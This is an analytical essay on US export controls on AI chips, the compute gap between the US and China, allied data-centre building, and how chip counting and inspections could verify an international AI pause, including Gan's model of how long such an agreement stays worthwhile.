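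Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies that operate there.

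| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Performance limits for chips (2022 and 2023) | In force, with later amendments |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory (2024) | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system (January 2025) | Never enforced; mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| Licences to sell the H20 and H200 to China | Required; official sales were paused as of April 2026 |
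| Licences for five more countries | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Limit on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026; existing services have 90 days to obtain a licence |

### The argument for controls

The case for restricting chip exports assumes that compute makes AI more capable, that the US and its allies control the supply of chips, and that the gap in compute that export controls create will widen as the world's total grows.

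#### Compute and capability

More compute makes models better, but differences in compute explain the differences between individual models poorly, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 show. A single leading training run also uses around 1% of the world's capacity, so a country with 10% could in principle match it. A country's share of compute matters much more for everything else that developers do with chips. A country with a seventh of another's compute can run about a seventh as many copies of the same model, whether to write software, search for security flaws or do AI research. Export controls are therefore better suited to limiting how much AI China can use than to limiting how good its best model is.

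#### Control of the supply

The supply of AI chips depends on Nvidia, TSMC and three memory makers. American export controls apply even to chips made in Taiwan, because the chipmakers use American technology. China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to shocks in chip supply, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

China's own production is the main challenge to this premise. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Memory limits Huawei's output most. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Huawei will have one-eleventh of Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, and that Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps suggest that Huawei's output will be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its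 output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Opponents of controls reply that closing the Chinese market to American chips helps Huawei, because Chinese companies must then buy its chips and the revenue funds better ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, objects that Huawei cannot meet existing demand, because controls on chipmaking equipment limit its factories, and that the Chinese government would guarantee it customers anyway. Later events support the first objection. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded its supply, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, American companies would take few customers from it. The objection will weaken if Huawei's output catches up with Chinese demand.

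Software also holds back Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. However, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the accelerators were 910Cs, they could have supplied enough compute, since 100 days at 25% utilisation would give about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-5.

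#### Whether the gap compounds

If the customs shares apply to the expected stock of 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, the US will have 36 million and China 5 million. If both stocks then grow 2.5× in a year, they will reach 90 million and 12.5 million. The difference would rise from 31 million to 77.5 million, but the US would still have 7.2 times as much as China. That ratio rises only if China's stock grows more slowly than the US stock. If China's grew 2× a year and the US stock grew 2.5×, the ratio would reach about 14 after three years.

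Huawei's memory shortage makes slower growth likely while the export controls hold, so the third premise depends on the second. Large legal chip sales would quickly make slower growth less likely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Fixed limits in a growing market

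Suppose that the US allowed exactly three million H200s, or 3 million H100e, to go to China every year from 2026. If the world's additions kept growing 2.5× a year, the quota would matter less each year:

| Year | World additions (H100e) | Quota as a share of additions | All quota chips so far as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 million | 10% | 6% |
| 2027 | 75 million | 4% | 5% |
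| 2028 | 190 million | 1.6% | 3% |
| 2029 | 470 million | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Even if limits on power and money held growth to 1.8× a year, the quota would fall from 10% of additions to 1.7% in 2029. A government could therefore reduce China's share by leaving the quota unchanged, but would have to raise the quota every year to keep that share constant.

A quota that is too small to let China keep up in total compute may still be large enough to train a dangerous model. Three million H100-equivalents working together for 100 days, in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, could perform 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is as much as one forecast for the largest training run of 2028.

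The effect of a fixed limit on per-chip performance also changes over time. A TPP of 4,800 is 0.30 H100e, which was close to the 0.33 H100e of the average chip Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022. By the third quarter of 2025 the average was 2.30 H100e, so a buyer needed almost eight chips at the limit to match one average chip. The rule had become far stricter relative to the best hardware, although the threshold had not changed. It had also begun to cover ordinary products, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games.

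The new limit on remote access will become outdated in the same way. The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 300 Blackwell chips, which fill just over four racks. If chips keep getting 1.6 times faster each year, the limit will be equivalent to about 30 chips in 2031. For now, a Chinese customer that stayed just under the limit at one site could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, 1% of Grok 4's training compute. As with compute thresholds, that amount of compute will become more useful as algorithms improve.

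### Why Chinese models trail by only months

Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both gaps would be longer if the comparisons included models that American companies have not released.

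The lag in hardware is much longer. With compute growing 2.5× a year, a 7.2-fold difference corresponds to a lag of about 26 months. The lag between the largest single sites is almost the same. Google's site in Nebraska had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size.

This looks like strong evidence that compute matters little, but much of the puzzle disappears once algorithms come into the calculation. At the central estimates, effective compute grows 17.5× a year. A developer with the same algorithms but less compute then trails by

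lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(17.5).

For a 7.2-fold gap, the lag is about eight months, though it could be anywhere from five to eleven because the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. A two-year hardware gap can therefore produce a gap of less than a year in models, as long as new methods spread quickly between the two countries.

The national ratio probably understates how far Chinese developers are behind in compute, though. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to mid-2025, and a 23-fold gap implies a lag of 13 months. Something else must explain the rest of the difference.

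Distillation is one possible reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered this the main reason for the narrowing, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation is the main cause, Chinese models should follow American ones closely but rarely overtake them, and the lag should grow when American companies restrict access to their models.

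Efficiency is another explanation. Developers with few chips have reason to look for methods that need less compute, and Hugging Face links the spread of Chinese open-weight models to such methods. But American companies can read the same papers and apply the methods on more chips, so efficiency explains a short lag better than it explains a lasting advantage.

If Chinese developers have been renting compute abroad, the gap in hardware available to them has been narrower than customs records suggest. If renting doubled the compute they could use, the 7.2-fold gap would become 3.6-fold and the expected lag would fall from eight months to five. The November rule offers a rough test because it requires existing services to have a licence by February 17, 2027. If renting was important, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year. A simultaneous crackdown on distillation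 or a large shipment of H200s would make the result hard to interpret.

A short lag between American and Chinese AI capabilities is weak evidence that export controls have failed, because nobody knows how short it would have been without them. It does show that controls cannot keep a capability out of China for long once American companies have it.

### Building in allied countries

Restricting China is one way to influence the division of compute. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue for another, a coalition of democracies that pools land, electricity, capital and supply chains to build AI data centres. They point out that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle site alone, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no known major site in operation. They think the countries that host the data centres will influence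 who controls AI and what values it reflects. They also think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would make accidents worse.

The practical case for building abroad is speed, since a country with spare power could open sites sooner than the US can connect them. That argument favours the Gulf, and the United Arab Emirates ranks beside the US at the top of Winter-Levy and colleagues' financial model. But if hosting brings influence over AI, a large site in the Emirates gives some of that influence to an authoritarian government. The region is also exposed to war, and a delay of a year and a half would drop the Emirates to fourth place in the model. Licence conditions and American ownership of the chips can limit the government's influence, but they do little about the risk of war.

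Whether foreign data centres add compute or only move it depends on what limits growth. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production has become a binding constraint. If so, every chip installed in Abu Dhabi or H200 sold to China leaves one fewer for data centres in the United States. But some American companies have chips waiting for power, which suggests that electricity is the tighter limit. If it is, foreign data centres can use chips that would otherwise sit idle. The case for building in allied countries is stronger if electricity is the limit, and a serious memory shortage would weaken it.

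Every foreign site also gives Chinese companies another place where they might rent or divert chips. To prevent that, the host government needs to know who has the chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on December 1, 2026 that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of the country's chip customers (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Malaysia has asked the US for those customers' names.

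## Counting compute to verify an international limit on AI

An agreement between rivals to slow or pause AI development would, unlike export controls, need the cooperation of the countries it restricts. Each side would want to check that the other was keeping its promises, and most proposals for doing this start by counting AI chips.

These proposals have gained support inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

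### Why chips are the thing to count

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the general case for governing AI through compute. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object. The paper lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs:

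- Detectability: large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity.
- Excludability: a government can keep a chip from someone, which is much harder with an algorithm.
- Quantifiability: people can measure and report computing power.
- Concentrated supply: a few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the most advanced manufacturing equipment.

Outsiders' experience supports the first property better than the third. Epoch AI, which has no right to inspect sites, had found 86 of them by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Compute is easy to measure only for someone with access to the owner's records or buildings, which is why the proposals rely on declarations and inspectors.

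A count of chips does not show how a country uses them, so Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry alongside ways to monitor chip use. They warn that such measures could expose commercial and strategic secrets and concentrate power, and that better algorithms and small specialised models will make the measures less effective. They advise governments to exclude small-scale computing from the controls and to review the controls periodically.

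Some promises about AI have little to do with large data centres, so counting chips would do little to verify them. One example is the agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

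### Declarations and inspections in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes one such agreement in detail. In this scenario, also called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

The scenario begins with a temporary halt to training. Each country declares its compute, and the halt lasts while the two negotiate permanent rules, according to *Executive summary*, an unofficial account of the plan. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes how the two countries then get control of the chips:

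1. They tell the chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.
2. They trace the chips already in use through sales records, and look for the large sites that hold most of them.
3. They move the chips to audited data centres, where each side can see what the other's chips are doing.

Training resumes at the audited sites in the early 2030s, under a ceiling on AI capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level for safety research.

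Alexander, who helped write Plan A, says the monitoring technology for the audited sites would take one or two years to develop. Counting chips could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay there. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

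The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Nobody has tried anything similar. Inspectors would need records of chip customers from many countries, and Malaysia's lack of proper records suggests that the task would be hard.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes stricter limits that could hold back AI development for decades. Countries would also gather their chips in declared data centres under this proposal. MIRI suggests monitoring training runs above 10^22 FLOP and banning those above 10^24, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. About 290 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. No plausible count of the world's chips could rule out a cluster that small, so enforcing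 a limit this low depends much more on monitoring how people use the chips than on counting them.

### What growth does to a small counting error

The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 1% error in counting them would be 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the largest data centre in the world in February 2025. In 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as the largest estimate for a 2026 training run.

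The same percentage covers more chips every year. If the stock stays on its recent trend, the numbers are:

| End of | World's stock (H100e) | 1% of the stock | What that 1% could do in 100 days | 200,000 H100e as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1% |
| 2026 | 50 million | 500,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.4% |
| 2027 | 125 million | 1.25 million | 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.16% |
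| 2028 | 310 million | 3.1 million | 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.06% |

Limits on power and money will probably slow this growth. Even if growth slows to 1.8× a year from the end of 2026, a 1% error in the count would be 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2028, more than the largest site holds today.

During a pause, the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total, because nobody else is training. In an ordinary race, hiding 1% of chips would matter little because competitors would be using the other 99%. Inspectors would have to become about 16 times as accurate between 2025 and 2028 to keep the hidden chips below the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. Better algorithms would make this even harder.

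Public estimates are much less accurate than this. Epoch AI's early mistake about Amazon's chips alone was about 0.7 million H100e. An inventory based on serial numbers would be much more accurate, but it would still have to account for chips that owners had scrapped. Nvidia's sales in the two fiscal years to January 2024 make up about 8% of a stock of 20 million H100e. If owners could not document what had happened to an eighth of those chips, the inventory would be about 1% short even if nobody had cheated. An agreement would therefore need records of retired chips and a procedure for resolving unintentional discrepancies before they led to accusations.

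Growth makes one part of verification easier. If the stock of chips grows 2.5× a year, 84% of the chips that exist two years after the first count will have been made since then. Inspectors could count those new chips at a handful of factories, and any chips they missed in the first count would become a shrinking share of the total.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A pause in training does not by itself stop chip production. If companies keep buying chips to serve customers, developers will have far more compute when the pause ends, and AI could then advance much faster than it would have before. People call this accumulated capacity an overhang. Over a five-year pause, growth of 2.5× a year would multiply the stock of compute by 98, and growth of 1.8× a year would multiply it by 19.

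Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a way to estimate the effect on the speed of progress. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. In the paper's main example, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Suppose that developers pause at the start of this stretch and then resume at full speed. Gan's equations give these times for the same 18 months of progress:

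| Growth of compute during and after the pause | After a two-year pause | After a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year (Gan's assumption) | 6.5 months | 1 month |
| 2.5× a year | 8.7 months | 2.5 months |
| 1.8× a year | 11 months | 4.9 months |
| No new chips until the pause ends | 18 months | 18 months |

On these assumptions, a long pause would give governments more time before development resumed but much less time to react afterwards. It could still be worthwhile if researchers used the pause to make AI safer. In Gan's simulations, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even with the overhang. That result assumes the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both countries carry on to the end, the probability is 79% with the pause, compared with 99% in a race.

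One reply to the overhang argument is that an agreement could also limit chip production. Factories are the easiest part of the supply chain to supervise, and Plan A already puts them under joint control. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending Plan A, guesses that the plan's chip rules would raise prices by a few percent. The price of computing power falls about 30% a year, which would offset a 5% increase in less than two months.

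A cap on production would cost much more than licensing does, because it would leave fewer chips for existing customers and cut the income the industry uses to repay its debts. Plan A also needs many more chips, because it relies on very large numbers of AI systems for safety research. To deal with the overhang, the plan puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them.

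*Executive summary* lists three conditions for this build-up to make sense: fast scaling must bring large benefits, verification must be reliable, and the destruction of the chips must be reliable. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that all three are necessary. The third is the least likely to hold, because governments would have to destroy their most valuable hardware in the middle of a crisis, just when they most wanted to use it. A production cap avoids that problem because the extra chips would never exist.

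### Gan's model of how long an agreement can last

Gan uses the growth of compute to calculate when an agreement would stop being worth keeping. In the main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause for 36 months. Before the pause, the follower's progress has two sources:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × gap.

The gap is the difference between the two countries' AI capability. The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month, about 10.6% in the example. If the leader stops with a gap G and the follower's own research continues at a constant pace a, the follower draws level after

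catch-up time = ln(1 + δ × G ÷ a) ÷ δ.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead suggests. In the example, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start, and the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Gan uses the term "response window" for the time the leader has to respond if the follower secretly breaks the pause. The leader has to discover the violation and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The gap stays the same while both countries comply, but the follower gains more chips, so it would catch up faster if it broke the pause later. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years.

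#### The two conditions for cooperation

Each country compares four outcomes, to which Gan assigns these values:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Monitoring discovers a violation at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that a violation stays secret for a whole window of w months is then e^(−mw). If the other country discovers it in time, both end up in a race. Cheating does not pay as long as

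3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Solving for m gives the first condition, which is that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating:

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w.

The second condition is that neither country loses more from monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and each loses 27 × m from monitoring, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

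| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The value of cooperating falls below 1.0, the value of a race, at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8, when too little of the scheduled pause remains for the follower to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

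However, "supportable" is a weak standard. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that would sustain the agreement has only a 32% chance of discovering a violation in time. The most that both countries would accept raises this to only 49%. Cheating would leave a country worse off on average, but it would still succeed about half the time or more. A government that insisted on reliable warning would refuse to sign. Even when an agreement is possible, a race remains a stable outcome, because neither country wants to pause if it expects the other to advance.

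### How the result depends on its assumptions

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows 4× a year, which is faster than the nine-month doubling Epoch AI measures for compute added worldwide. Individual developers have increased their compute that fast, but only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If compute doubles every nine months and the initial catch-up time is still 12 months, cooperation in Gan's equations stays supportable until about month 27 instead of month 18.9. If compute grew only 1.8× a year, the agreement would last as long as the follower still had time to catch up.

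The example also makes the follower very weak, which has the opposite effect. Its own research is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. China's real position is stronger, whether measured by its share of AI compute (about a seventh of America's) or by Z.ai's spending on research compute (about one twenty-third of OpenAI's). A follower with more compute relies less on diffusion, so its progress fades less as it catches up. Keeping the six-month lag and putting these ratios into Gan's equations gives approximate dates for the end of cooperation:

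| The follower's research compute | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's example | Month 19 | Month 27 |
| 1/23 of the leader's | Month 12 | Month 20 |
| 1/7 of the leader's | Month 4 | Month 8 |

The follower's strength therefore matters at least as much as the growth rate. If China could use its whole seventh, the agreement would fail within a year even with the slower growth. Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months from the start, too little time for any agreement unless monitoring became cheaper.

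Chip inspections could make catching up much slower. Gan's secret programme has all of the follower's usual research compute, but under Plan A it would have only the chips that inspectors had failed to find. With 1.5% of its usual research compute, the follower in the original example would need about 24 months to catch up at the start and about 16 months after two years, instead of 12 and 5.74. If inspectors also accounted for every new chip, the secret programme could not grow, and catching up would take about 33 months whenever it began. Either result would keep the response window long enough throughout the pause. The real times would probably be longer, because copying a rival's methods takes compute in practice, while diffusion in the model takes none.

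Limiting chip production would help for the same reason. The response window shrinks only because compute grows during the pause. If the stock of chips were fixed, the window would stay the same length, and the agreement would not stop being worthwhile after a certain date.

The values of the four outcomes are less certain than any of this. Gan chose them and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says that some are not based on evidence. The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If both governments believed the scenario's estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, cooperation could be supported only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to keep waiting, and the follower would know this.

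Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the final capability level first, at month 39.6. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The leader could also cheat, and Gan assumes the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrank as compute grew, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

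The monitoring cost doesn't include the loss of secrecy. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to reassure a rival can also threaten a country's security. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about military projects or a company's methods. If governments considered that loss as large as the direct cost of monitoring, the total cost would double, and no agreement would be possible in Gan's example.

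The time available to respond can shrink even if the lead stays the same. An agreement that allowed chips to accumulate would therefore need inspections that became faster or more accurate every year, or an earlier planned end. The dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

### Preparing before an agreement exists

Governments can work on verification without first agreeing to a pause. Harack argues that research and policy changes now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security concern, the two factors that determine whether Gan's agreement can start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can verify that research, the agreement in Gan's example lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

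In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. They will also set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

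An incident channel is a much smaller commitment than an exchange of chip inventories. Each country could start by keeping its own records, requiring sellers and data-centre owners to report where chips go and when they are scrapped. Rivals would learn nothing from those records until a government chose to share them. Reconstructing the records later would be much harder, because several more years of growth would have multiplied the number of chips.
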